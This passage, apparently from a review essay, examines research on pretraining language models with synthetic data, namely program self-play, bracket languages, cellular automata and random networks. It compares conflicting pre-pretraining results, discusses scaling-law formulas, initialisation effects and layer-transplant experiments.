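The full formula works best overall, though removing the absolute value helps on text and code. Rewarding the actual fall in loss after an update, which seems more natural, did badly, partly because some of those runs diverged. Reversing the sign of the reward raised the loss on text to 10.62, which is worse than random guessing.

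The shuffled variant is the most informative. It gives each program another program's reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which programs were useful. This made the results worse, and Cowsik and colleagues conclude that the link between program and reward matters. The results support that conclusion, but the shuffled version still kept about three-quarters of the full method's improvement over random programs on text, and more than a third on photographs. This remaining improvement must come from something other than the reward signal, plausibly the archive, which gives deeply nested programs the same chance of selection as simple ones, whatever their reward. The variants can't test that explanation because they change only the reward.

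### Zero-shot results

For the main experiment, Cowsik and colleagues trained models with up to 24.4 million parameters on as many as 34 billion tokens of program output. They often averaged the predictions of several separately trained models, which lowered the loss further. For each natural dataset, they took the lowest loss at each compute budget and fitted a curve of the form

L = E + A/F^b

where F is the compute, E is the floor that the loss approaches, and b is the scaling exponent. The fits were good on all kinds of data, so the loss fell predictably as the models spent more compute on data that contained no text, images or sound. With the exponent for text, 0.123, ten times as much compute removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor.

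They compared this with two fixed generators. The first drew random programs from the same language, including its shortcuts, and the loss of the model trained on them fell far more slowly. A language that can express every computable pattern is evidently not enough, because a learner with limited compute has to see the useful patterns often.

The second produced strings from random context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing a symbol with a sequence of others. For instance, the rules "S becomes aSb" and "S becomes c" generate c, acb, aacbb and other strings in which every "a" has a matching "b". Each training sequence contained many strings from one new grammar with up to eight replaceable symbols. Training on these strings worked better than self-play for text and code, but much worse for images, melodies and speech.

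Grammars, produced by a simple generator based on a linguist's idea of sentence structure, prepared models for language better than self-play did, even though self-play had a larger space to search and a reward that adapted to the learner. This result is important for the question of what replaces human text. The grammars also take less compute to run. Self-play's advantage is that it suits a wider range of data, since the models trained on grammars did worse on data without that kind of structure.

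To check that the generator had improved, the researchers saved its programs at different stages and trained new 1-million-parameter models on each collection. Models trained on later collections had lower losses on text, audio and images. The later collections also had higher epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure described in the previous section.

Cowsik and colleagues still needed web text and DNA to tune their settings, because success at predicting program output isn't a reliable guide to success on other data. The random-program baseline was tuned with the same data, so the comparison is fair. But anyone using the method on a completely new kind of data would need some of that data to tune it.

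### In-context tasks and number sequences

Cowsik and colleagues also tested the learner on six in-context learning tasks. Three involve symbols: reversing a string, predicting the next item removed from a stack, and recalling which value goes with a key. The other three involve finding the sum, maximum or minimum of some numbers. A prompt for the sum task might be 0, 17, 5, 22, 0, 40, 9, 49, 0, 30, 12. Each 0 starts a new example, and the correct next number is 42.

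With enough examples, the self-play model got close to 100% on the three symbol tasks and improved steadily on the others. The grammar model was good at recall but learned little of the rest, and the random-program model showed hardly any in-context learning.

The sum task gives some idea of how the model arrives at an answer. At first it predicts common bytes, then it copies earlier ones, and after several confident mistakes its predictions spread out widely. It gets the lower four binary digits of the sum right after about four examples, and the upper four by eight.

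Because these abilities come from generated data alone, they are good evidence that in-context learning doesn't require human text. However, the tasks suit the generator, since its language adds bytes with the same wrap-around at 256 as the sum task, and its programs constantly move and copy values. None of the six tasks requires the model to infer anything about meaning.

The generator's programs are easier to interpret than the learner's weights. Several of the programs print well-known mathematical sequences. One of the shortcuts in the language empties a cell and adds its value to each of the next two cells. A program that repeatedly prints a cell, uses this shortcut and moves right will print the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...). Programs for geometric sequences such as 1, 3, 9, 27 had first appeared by round 256, and programs for Fibonacci, quadratic and cubic sequences by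 round 512.

The researchers then drew 164 million random programs from the same language. Simple arithmetic sequences occurred 1,526 times, but none of the other four types appeared. With 95% confidence, the chance of a random program producing any given one of those four is below about 1 in 55 million. At 1,024 programs a round, random sampling would therefore need more than 53,000 rounds on average to find a given type.

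The comparison, if anything, understates the gap, because the team saved self-play programs only once every 256 rounds and may have missed earlier examples. Self-play searches the space of programs much better than chance. Testing whether these particular sequences help the learner predict text or images would require removing them from the training data, which Cowsik and colleagues leave to future work.

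### A formula with two kinds of data

To explain the scaling results, Cowsik and colleagues take the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and split its data term, B/D^β, into two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

D_c is the effective amount of contingent information available to the model, and D_u is the effective amount of shared structure.

During self-play, no new contingent information arrives, so the term B/D_c^β stays constant and becomes part of a higher floor, E′. Only D_u can grow. If it grows as a power of the number of training tokens T, so that D_u ∝ T^η, the formula becomes

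L = E′ + A/N^α + C′/T^(γη)

and the loss falls as a power law, with a data exponent of γη.

Human text supplies both resources. If D_c ∝ D^ν and D_u ∝ D^μ, then

L = E + A/N^α + B′/D^(βν) + C′/D^(γμ)

With enough data, the slower-falling term makes up most of what is left. Fitting a single exponent to human text therefore gives roughly the smaller of βν and γμ.

Self-play can improve only by adding shared structure, yet its exponents are similar to those published for models trained on natural data. From this similarity, Cowsik and colleagues cautiously infer that shared structure may account for an important part of the gains from more natural data.

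Two features of the derivation limit how much it can explain. The power law in its result comes from its assumption that self-play produces structure at a power-law rate. The formula would also give an infinite loss if D_c were really zero, so D_c must include the contingent information that a model picks up from its context, such as which characters an English passage uses.

### Whether the exponents support the inference

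The inference fails even if the formula is right. The table below gives two sets of exponents, chosen only to satisfy the formula:

| | Structure limits training | Contingent information limits training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play exponent, γη | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Structure term for human text, γμ | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 |
| Contingent term for human text, βν | 0.5 | 0.3 |
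| Exponent fitted to human text | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Measuring only the first and last rows would show a perfect match in both cases. In the second case, though, more human text helps mainly by supplying contingent information. This is possible because the formula does not connect η, the rate at which a program generator produces structure, to μ, the rate at which human text supplies it.

If the exponents matched closely for many kinds of data, coincidence would be a less likely explanation. But the matches are loose:

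| Data | Self-play | Published, natural training data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.099 |
| Photographs, two encodings | 0.066 and 0.145 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Speech, 16-bit and 8-bit | 0.141 and 0.260 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

The published range for text is wide, and the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues implies a value of about 0.18, well outside it. For photographs, changing only the order in which a file lists the red, green and blue values more than doubles the self-play exponent. Cowsik and colleagues note that DNA doesn't match at all.

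These exponents are also for compute, so they combine the effects of data and model size. When the two are balanced, the compute exponent is αβ/(α+β), where α is the exponent for model size and β the exponent for data. With α = 0.35, data exponents of 0.2 and 0.4 give compute exponents of 0.13 and 0.19. A twofold difference between data exponents can therefore look fairly small in the table.

The size of each term and the height of the floor also can't be inferred from an exponent. For example, if one model's loss is 1 + 4/F^0.1 and another's is 5 + 3/F^0.1, their exponents are identical, but their losses at F = 10^10 are 1.4 and 5.3, and with unlimited compute they would be 1 and 5. If a self-play model has a much higher floor than a model that trains on text, learning the missing contingent information could lower its loss more than everything it learned from self-play.

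An experiment with natural data tests more directly how far different kinds of data can replace one another. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 20 million parameters on the raw bytes of text, images and audio. Images and audio did not make up for missing text, as they should have if a shortage of shared structure had been holding the models back. Models trained on 33 gigabytes of text predicted new text better than models trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text plus an equal amount of images or audio.

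This is evidence against a large role for structure shared across such different kinds of data, at least in models about the size of those of Cowsik and colleagues. It isn't decisive, because 33 gigabytes is a lot of text for such a small model, which may have been limited more by its size than by a lack of data. Shared structure could also be more useful when it comes from programs selected for the purpose than from photographs.

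### Losses in absolute terms

The same study gives compression figures to compare with the self-play results. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and its loss in bits per byte corresponds to the size of the compressed file. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues' best model reduced a gigabyte of Reddit posts to 21.7% of its size, or about 1.74 bits per byte, including the space for the model's weights. The standard compression program gzip reached 39.4%, or 3.15 bits per byte.

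| Predictor | Bits per byte on text |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.00 |
| Learner trained on random programs, 1 million parameters | 7.75 |
| Learner trained by self-play, 1 million parameters | 5.34 |
| gzip | 3.15 |
| Transformer trained on natural text, up to 20 million parameters | 1.74 |

The self-play figures are for web text instead of Reddit posts, and larger self-play models do better than the 1-million-parameter version in the table. Still, the gap between self-play and natural text is more than three bits per byte, larger than the 2.7-bit gap between self-play and random guessing.

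The loss of 5.34 bits per byte is also less impressive than it might seem. A simple table of how often each character occurs in English could predict text with a loss of roughly 4.5 to 5 bits per byte. The small self-play model has to infer those frequencies from its context, which is a real ability, but it doesn't yet predict as well as the table.

DNA is a similar case. The data uses eight symbols, the four bases in upper and lower case, and long stretches have the same case. A predictor that assigned high probability to the case staying the same and guessed among the four bases would need slightly more than 2 bits per symbol. The 1-million-parameter self-play model needed 2.29. A large part of the fall from 8 bits may therefore come from identifying the few symbols the sequence contains, which could also help explain the unusually steep exponent.

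These low scores come from small models, and larger ones might do better. Nobody has yet trained a self-play model of this kind with even 100 million parameters. The method might also be more useful as preparation for training on natural data than as a replacement for it. Bloem found that models trained this way later learned faster from natural data than untrained models did, and Cowsik and colleagues found the same.

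## Experiments that put abstract data before human text

Pre-pretraining trains a model on abstract data first, to give it a head start when it later learns from human text. Papers from 2025 and early 2026 reported that this first phase made models better at predicting language or let them reach the same loss with less text. Two larger studies from September and October 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether pre-pretraining is worth doing.

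### Bracket strings

Researchers have most often tested data from two bracket languages. k-Dyck is the set of balanced strings made from k types of bracket, such as `([{}])`. Every bracket must close, and only the most recent one still open can close next. k-Shuffle Dyck drops the second condition, so pairs may cross, as in `([{])}`. It requires only that each type have at least as many opening brackets as closing ones at every point in the string, and equal numbers by the end.

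Suppose a generator with 64 bracket types has printed `([{` and is equally likely to open or close a bracket next. Half of the probability is spread evenly over the 64 opening brackets. In k-Dyck, the other half goes to `}`, the only bracket that can close next, so a model that has learned the rule has an average loss of 4 bits, compared with 7 bits for guessing uniformly among all 128 symbols. In k-Shuffle Dyck, the three possible closing brackets share the second half, and the best achievable loss is about 4.8 bits. In both cases the model has to keep track of which brackets are open, however far back they were opened.

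Hu and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect k-Shuffle Dyck to work best. They proposed that a useful language should have hierarchical structure, as human language does, and that a transformer should be able to learn it in a way that extends to longer strings. They tested learnability using C-RASP, a restricted programming language whose programs a transformer can always carry out. A C-RASP program can count brackets, which is enough to check k-Shuffle Dyck or strings with a single bracket type. It can't match nested brackets of several types or check whether the second half of a string copies the first.

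Their experiments with a 160-million-parameter model and 665 million tokens of web text partly fit the theory. k-Shuffle Dyck gave the lowest final loss and needed only 500 training steps, or about 30 million tokens. k-Dyck came second and needed about 1,000 steps, while copied strings didn't help. However, k-Dyck also beat the single-bracket language, which meets both of the theory's conditions, possibly because a language with only two symbols offers less to learn. Bracket training beyond the best amount made the final model worse, and a first phase on random strings was worse than none.

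In Stern and colleagues' largest experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters reached the baseline's final loss with 33% fewer tokens. The baseline had trained on about 1.6 billion tokens of human text. They also report this result as a fall of about 0.6% in loss, or 2% in perplexity. The percentage saved in tokens is much larger because loss falls slowly towards the end of a run, when a small improvement can take a lot of extra text.

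### Cellular automata

Lee and colleagues turn a cellular automaton into a sequence of tokens as follows:

1. They fill a 12 × 12 grid at random with ten colours. The edges wrap around, so every cell has eight neighbours.
2. The random network that serves as the update rule scores the ten colours for each cell's next state, and the cell almost always takes the colour with the highest score.
3. They discard the run if the compression program gzip shrinks it to less than half its original size.
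4. They cut each grid into 36 patches of 2 × 2 cells. Four cells with ten colours can form 10,000 patterns, and each pattern has its own token. With a start and an end token, a grid takes up 38 tokens, so a sequence of 1,024 tokens holds almost 27 grids.

The models had 400 million to 3 billion parameters and trained first on 164 million tokens of abstract data, then on web text, mathematics or code. The amount of human text was around 20 tokens per parameter or more in the largest runs. In most settings, the first phase lowered final perplexity by 4 to 6%, and the models reached the baseline's final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. The best 400-million-parameter model improved by 8.6%. On educational web pages, the gain grew from 4% at 1.6 billion parameters to 6% at 3 billion.

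Models trained first on automata also did better than models trained first on human text. Even when the human-text phase had 1.6 billion tokens, about ten times as many as the automata phase, the automata model finished with 5% lower perplexity. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model mostly learns shallow local patterns early in training on human text, whereas automata require it to infer a rule from context from the start. However, their human-text control used a separate training phase, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

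Results on reasoning tests were more mixed. After fine-tuning, the share of school mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. Performance on a standard programming test did not improve significantly.

Using more complex automata, or more of them, didn't always improve results. Code benefited most from runs that gzip compressed to 30–40% of their size, and web text benefited most from runs that stayed above 50%. Automata with two colours kept improving the results as their share of training grew, while the gains from those with ten or fifteen colours levelled off.

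### Noisy text

A related method may be particularly useful when the human text is noisy. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) generated sequences with 1,000 small recurrent networks that had fixed random weights. They trained models on these sequences for 500 steps, then on web text in which random tokens replaced some of the sequences.

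The first phase lowered the loss on clean text at every noise level, and lowered it more when there was more noise. With 15% noise, a 1-billion-parameter model needed 49% fewer tokens to match the baseline, after a first phase of 65 million tokens. Its loss fell by 0.10 to 0.15 across the noise levels, a reduction of about 10 to 14% in perplexity and more than in the other studies. k-Shuffle Dyck gave smaller gains, and extra clean web text gave very little.

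The variety of the data mattered. One or ten generators gave little benefit, and the gains appeared at around 100. Generators with much larger internal states were nearly useless, probably because the phase was too short for the model to learn their patterns.

These comparisons are additive, but accounting for the extra 65 million tokens of training would not change the result much. A more serious question for all the early papers is whether the baseline was as good as it could have been.

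### The baseline's starting weights

Developers set a model's weights to random values before training. Stern and colleagues found that the choice of these values can determine whether abstract data seems to help.

They first repeated one of the experiments by Lee and colleagues, with a 400-million-parameter model, 164 million automata tokens and about 9 billion tokens of web text. The automata phase lowered perplexity by 5.4%. The original paper reported 8.6% for this setting, but it left out some details of the model and data, so an exact match was unlikely.

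Stern and colleagues then changed the starting values of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. The original code drew these numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and most of the other weights from one with a standard deviation of 0.02. When they used 0.02 for the embeddings too, the baseline's perplexity fell by 9.0%. The automata model also improved, but only enough to match the improved baseline.

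For example, if the original baseline had a perplexity of 100, the automata phase would bring it down to 94.6. The new embeddings alone would bring it down to 91, and adding the automata phase would leave it at about 91.

Stern and colleagues don't establish why the two changes overlap. One plausible reason is that a transformer's layers add their outputs to the embeddings, and very large embeddings outweigh those outputs early in training. A first phase of training would give the layers time to adjust. The layers carry over to the human text but the automata embeddings don't, so the adjustment would look like something learned from automata.

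Lee and colleagues also compared automata training with an initialisation method that imitates simple statistics of trained weights. Automata training did better, which makes it less likely that the first phase only gives the weights a better overall distribution. However, the comparison doesn't test whether the baseline's embeddings started at a good scale.

In the reproduction, Stern and colleagues didn't search for the best amount of automata data under the new initialisation, so a different amount might have restored some of the gain. Their later experiments did include such a search.

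### Adding abstract data to a fixed amount of text

Stern and colleagues ran their additive tests on a 336-million-parameter model and tuned each method separately. They tried three initialisations, including a "spectral" one that scales each layer's weights according to the layer's size and starts some layers at zero.

Training first on either automata or k-Shuffle Dyck data beat the best baseline when the model then saw 50 million or 100 million tokens of human text, amounts comparable to what a person might learn language from. This is good evidence that abstract data can teach a model something useful for language. But the best automata phase used 500 million tokens, five to ten times as many as the human text that followed.

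With 1 billion tokens of human text, the gain from abstract data disappeared under the spectral initialisation, which gave the lowest loss for every method at that budget. The gain persisted under the other two initialisations, so a researcher who tried only one of those two would have concluded that abstract data still helps.

In the search at 1 billion tokens, the best k-Shuffle Dyck phase had just 5 million tokens and a peak learning rate more than 3,000 times lower than the rate for human text. The best automata phase used the same low rate, so both phases hardly changed the weights.

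Hu and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter model on only 1.6 tokens per parameter, so the small amount of text may explain part of the gain they found. It can't explain the results of Lee and colleagues, who used far more text. Initialisation better explains those results, although the reproduction covers only one of their model sizes.

### Replacing text with abstract data

Stern and colleagues also ran compute-matched tests in three situations.

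In the first, text was plentiful and compute was limited to 1, 3 or 9 × 10^18 operations. They searched for the best model size and training settings for each method at each budget. The table gives the loss on web text in bits per byte, averaged over three runs. The last row is an estimate based on how the baseline scales, with loss roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.052.

| First phase | 1 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^18 |
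|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| Automata, 1% of compute | 0.9803 | 0.9239 | 0.8751 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck, 1% | 0.9802 | 0.9248 | 0.8765 |
| Automata, 5% | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck, 5% | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
| None, with 5% of compute left unused | 0.982 | 0.926 | 0.876 |

Abstract data never improved the loss, though the differences were small. Models trained on it with 5% of their compute did about as well as they would have without that compute, or slightly worse.

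The 1% results are a weaker test because, at the batch sizes from the search, the first phase lasted a few dozen updates at most. Hu and colleagues recommend 500.

The second situation is closer to how developers train models for wide use. A model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, about 57 per parameter. Abstract data replaced the first 500 million tokens, which took about 500 updates. Neither automata nor k-Shuffle Dyck data lowered the loss.

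In the third situation, the model had only 100 million tokens of human text and a budget of 10^18 operations, so the baseline had to repeat the text. Using 1%, 5% or 10% of the compute for abstract data instead always made the loss worse, even though abstract data should be most likely to help when human text is scarce.

But that test covers only mild scarcity. The budget allowed the best baseline, with about 561 million parameters, roughly three passes over its text. Stern and colleagues cite earlier work that found up to four passes are almost as good as new text. Abstract data might do better against a tenth or twentieth pass, but they didn't test that.

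Computer code did no better, and neither did a kind of data that Stern and colleagues designed, which declares invented names and values and refers to them later. After "declare r Q S T", for instance, "reference r" is usually followed by "Q S T". At the smallest budget with plentiful text, both kinds of data raised the average score on 22 benchmarks, but so did a first phase on ordinary web text.

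### Six languages and three runs each

In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested how much the bracket results depend on the language, the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and chance. They trained models for 500 steps on brackets, then on about 655 million tokens of English, Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch or Finnish. For each language they tested eight set-ups, which combined k-Dyck or k-Shuffle Dyck, 64 or 128 bracket types, and one of two tokenizers. They ran each set-up with three random seeds.

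For their smallest models, the results were:

| Language | Gain in all three runs | Mixed | Loss in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Danish | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Czech | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Dutch | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Finnish | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Albanian | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The English gains held up well across seeds. In the other languages, more than half of the set-ups helped in some runs and hurt in others when only the seed changed. Results for larger models also varied a lot between runs. Riazhskykh and colleagues point out that the 33% saving at 1 billion parameters came from a single run.

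The tokenizer made a big difference. Outside English, 11 of 20 set-ups gave consistent gains with Llama 3's tokenizer, but only 2 of 20 with Gemma 3's. Each bracket appears in the data as a number, and the Gemma tokenizer splits numbers into digits. Bracket 209 therefore takes three tokens, so a sequence of fixed length contains fewer brackets. The model also has to learn which digits belong together before it can learn which brackets match.

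One combination, the Llama tokenizer with 128-type k-Dyck, improved the smallest models in every run in all six languages. But all the models trained on fewer than three tokens of human text per parameter, so these results are weak evidence about models with a normal amount of training.

### Larger models and more text

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues came to a much more positive conclusion in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, But Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). They trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on four mixtures of web text, code, mathematics and other sources. The first phase was 500 steps of k-Shuffle Dyck, or about 1.05 billion tokens. They measured average accuracy, rather than validation loss, on ten benchmarks covering reading, science, common sense and predicting the last word of a passage.

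After 21 billion tokens of human text, the bracket models were ahead by an average of 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. A control group that spent the first 500 steps on human text stayed within 0.4 points of the baseline at each size. The bracket models beat the control in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and mixture.

The lead also lasted through longer training. Over a run of 100 billion tokens, the bracket phase put a 3-billion-parameter model trained on pure web text ahead by an average of 1.0 point, and one trained on Marin, a mostly-web mixture, ahead by 1.3. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 75.5 billion tokens of Marin was 0.6 points ahead.

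On Marin, the 3-billion-parameter bracket model scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the baseline scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The first phase used about 1% of the full run's compute and saved at least 21 billion tokens. The saving was smaller on pure web text, where the bracket model scored 55.2 after 63 billion tokens and the baseline scored 55.9 after 84 billion.

The benefit depended on the human text in ways that are hard to explain. It almost vanished when Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the web pages from Marin, leaving only code and mathematics. But it was zero or negative for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on OLMo 3, a mixture with a lot of scientific material that is still 77% web text. Reducing Marin's share of web text to 77% by adding mathematics didn't reduce the benefit.

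The type of abstract data also mattered. At 3 billion parameters, training on automata raised the average score by 1.2 points, almost as much as training on brackets did. Training on the task of removing duplicates from a list, one of those Jiang and colleagues had used, lowered it by 7.2 points.

### What could reconcile the results

The longest run by Stern and colleagues and the 3-billion-parameter runs by Yamaguchi and colleagues differ in many ways besides model size:

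| | Stern and colleagues | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 49.5 billion tokens | 21 or 100 billion tokens |
| Abstract data | 0.5 billion tokens, in place of text | 1.05 billion tokens, on top of text |
| Main measure | Validation loss | Ten benchmarks |
| Initialisation | Spectral | Not stated |
| Optimiser | Mainly Muon | AdamW |
| Learning rate | Tuned for each method | Same for all methods |
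| Embeddings after the first phase | New | Carried over |
| Runs per result | Three | One, except on Marin |

Extra compute alone doesn't explain the disagreement. On Marin, the 3-billion-parameter baseline gained 3.7 points when its text doubled from 21 to 42 billion tokens. At that rate, using the first phase to train on another 1.05 billion tokens of text would add about 0.3 points, much less than the average gain of 1.3 points from training on brackets.

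The control run's schedule doesn't explain the bracket models' advantage either. Like earlier researchers, Yamaguchi and colleagues reset the optimiser after the control's first phase, a step that Stern and colleagues found harmful. But at 3 billion parameters the control gained 0.2 points, close to the 0.3 that the extra text should provide. The bracket models also beat the plain baseline, which had no reset.

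Chance could explain some of the results but not all of them. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the 3-billion-parameter Marin experiment with three seeds, and the gains were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The 7-billion-parameter result is much less certain. It comes from one pair of runs, and its lead of 0.6 points is about as large as the difference between baseline seeds at 3 billion parameters. The lead was positive at all four checkpoints, but checkpoints from the same run aren't independent tests.

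The choice of measure could explain more. In the repeated Marin experiment, scores rose by about 3 points on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, and on LAMBADA, where it predicts the last word. Scores did not rise on RACE, a set of exam questions about longer texts. If brackets improve a skill that only a few tokens depend on, they could raise some benchmark scores without changing average loss much.

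Stern and colleagues also ran benchmarks. In their longest run, the baseline scored 0.263 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The automata model scored 0.264 and the bracket model 0.262. With three runs each and a standard deviation of almost 0.01, this comparison could miss a difference of up to about 0.02. The results therefore don't rule out a gain like the one Yamaguchi and colleagues found, which would be roughly that size.

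Still, loss probably improved at least a little in the Marin runs. HellaSwag compares the probabilities a model gives to different continuations, so a steady gain of 3 points would normally come with better prediction of text. Reporting validation loss for the existing models would show whether it did, with little extra work.

Initialisation is the hardest difference to assess, because Yamaguchi and colleagues don't give the scale of their starting weights. They probably didn't use the large embeddings that weakened the baseline of Lee and colleagues, because their models use the same table of numbers to represent input tokens and to score possible outputs. If that table started with a standard deviation of 1, an untrained model would be far too confident in its predictions.

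In the additive tests by Stern and colleagues, though, the gain at 1 billion tokens persisted even with small embeddings and disappeared only with the spectral initialisation. The best choice also depended on the architecture. In the reproduction of the automata experiment, small embeddings worked better than the spectral method.

The learning rate raises a similar problem. Yamaguchi and colleagues used the same peak rate for every model from 500 million to 3 billion parameters, whether or not it trained on brackets first. If that rate or the starting weights were far from ideal for the baseline, the first phase could be compensating for a poor set-up instead of teaching the model something it would learn slowly from human text.

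The two studies still disagree about larger models. Stern and colleagues fitted scaling curves to models below 1 billion parameters and concluded that these methods probably wouldn't overtake human text at larger scales. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained larger models and found a repeatable benchmark gain for very little compute. A useful next test would repeat the 3-billion-parameter Marin experiment with several initialisations, tune the learning rate separately for each method, and measure both loss and benchmarks.

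## What models carry over from abstract data to language

Where pre-pretraining helps, some of what a model learns from abstract data can carry over to language. Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky found this in *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020), where they trained recurrent networks on music and computer code before testing them on human language. Ryokan Ri and Yoshimasa Tsuruoka found it with invented languages in *Pretraining with Artificial Language* (2022). In *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022), Yuhuai Wu, Felix Li and Percy Liang traced part of such gains to simple statistics of the trained weights, such as their average and spread. Random weights with the same statistics gave some of the benefit.

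### Transplanting layers

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. The first is attention, which gathers information from earlier tokens. It consists of several heads, each of which decides how much weight to give every earlier position. The second is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the result separately at each position. A layer transplant tests which part has learned something useful:

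1. Train a model on abstract data.
2. Copy only its attention weights, or only its MLP weights, into a new model whose other weights are random.
3. Train all of the new model's weights on the target task, and compare it with a model that started from random weights throughout.

Jiang and colleagues did this with tiny two-layer models and a retrieval task. The prompt lists 30 markers, each followed by a value, then repeats one marker, and the model has to give the value that went with it. Models that started from random weights were right 11.3% of the time. The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs after training on different abstract tasks:

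| Abstract task | Whole model copied | Attention only | MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Reversing a sequence | 33.3% | 98.6% | 7.3% |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| Nested brackets, 4 types | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Cellular automaton (rule 110) | 10.5% | 11.6% | 8.7% |

The attention layers of the copying model had learned almost everything the new task required, but the model's other weights interfered with it. In the bracket model, the attention layers and the other weights were useful only together.

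The best source also depended on the task. Training on the automaton didn't help with retrieval, but it raised accuracy on reversed-digit addition from 76% to 91%. Jiang and colleagues then built a model with attention layers from the duplicate-removal task and MLPs from the automaton. It averaged 89% over four tasks, compared with 57% from a random start and 81% with the transplanted attention layers alone.

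On real data, the best part of the model to transplant depended on the target. Transplanting attention worked best for Java code without comments, and transplanting MLPs worked best for Wikipedia and web text. Copying the whole model worked best for code with comments and for mathematics problems written partly in words. On web text, a fully copied model needed 55% as much text as the baseline to reach the same loss, and a model with only the MLPs copied needed 42%. The benefit of transplanting MLPs is puzzling because researchers usually think of MLPs as where models store facts, and abstract data contains no facts about the world.

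Lee and colleagues reached a different conclusion about web text. They started from models trained on neural cellular automata and reset one part at a time to random values. Resetting attention hurt performance most on both web text and code. Keeping the automata-trained MLPs made results on web text worse but hardly affected code.

The two studies used different abstract data, which may explain the disagreement. Their methods also measure different things. In the bracket row of the table, resetting either part destroys the gain, so a reset test would make both parts look essential, while a transplant test would make both look useless. In Lee and colleagues' study, the attention layers may have carried over some adjustment to the large starting embeddings as well as any skill.

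### Skills or better starting weights

Jiang and colleagues tested the explanation from weight statistics by shuffling the weights within each layer of their best small models, which keeps the trained values but scrambles their arrangement. Accuracy on the retrieval task fell from 98.9% to 17.2%, and accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 87.8% to 61.0%, close to the 59.1% of a random start. Sorting accuracy, however, fell only from 98.7% to 94.2%. A random start reached 82.7%, so about 70% of the gain over a random start survived the shuffle.

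Lee and colleagues found that automata training lowered perplexity on web text from 17.83 to 16.32. Random weights with simple statistics copied from the automata-trained weights lowered it only to 17.77, about 4% of that gain.

After training on abstract data, some attention heads in Jiang and colleagues' small models concentrated on a few positions instead of spreading their weight widely. Transplanting only the three most concentrated heads worked at least as well as transplanting all of them, while transplanting the three least concentrated gave no benefit. Forcing heads in an untrained model to concentrate didn't reproduce the gain, so which positions they attend to must matter.

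Lee and colleagues looked for induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head attends to B. They gave models random sequences followed by exact repeats, and counted the heads that attended to the correct earlier token more strongly than 99% of heads in untrained models did. Automata-trained models had 22 times as many of these heads as untrained models. Since 1% of heads in untrained models pass this test, roughly a fifth of all heads in the automata-trained models passed.

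That is good evidence that a model can learn to copy from context by training on automata, before it trains on any text. Models also learn this skill from ordinary text, so the benefit may be that they learn it sooner.

### A grammar taken from English, and piano music

If models mainly carry over grammar, abstract data with English-like grammar should work especially well. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, made a comparison that bears on this. They trained small models on one kind of data and then on equal amounts of English, Dutch and Mandarin Chinese, with five runs for each kind. The first-phase data included:

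- strings from a grammar whose rules came from parsed English sentences, with arbitrary symbols in place of words
- cellular automata with 16 or 256 possible cell states
- piano music
- protein sequences
- random numbers

The grammar, the music and the 16-state automata lowered the loss most. With the best sources, a model matched the baseline's final loss using only about 60% as many tokens, even counting those from the first phase. But the loss curves for grammar and piano music overlapped, so rules taken from English gave no advantage over music. Making some symbols much more common than others, as some words are in real text, also made no difference.

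Protein data and random numbers each helped only a little. Since random numbers contain no pattern to learn, the small gain from them probably came from better-scaled weights. Hu and colleagues had found that random strings made their model worse, so even this effect may depend on the set-up. Training first on English Wikipedia helped far more than any other source.

Veitsman and colleagues also measured how far the attention weights moved during language training, relative to their initial size in that phase. The average was about 0.34 for the best abstract sources, and smaller movements went with lower loss (correlation 0.96). They suggest that a good first phase leaves the weights closer to where language training will take them. Part of the correlation could be an artefact, because a first phase that enlarges the weights makes any later movement look smaller. Training on 256-state automata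 provides some evidence against this. It changed the weights a lot, but they still moved as much as the baseline's during language training, and the early advantage in loss had disappeared by 220 million tokens.

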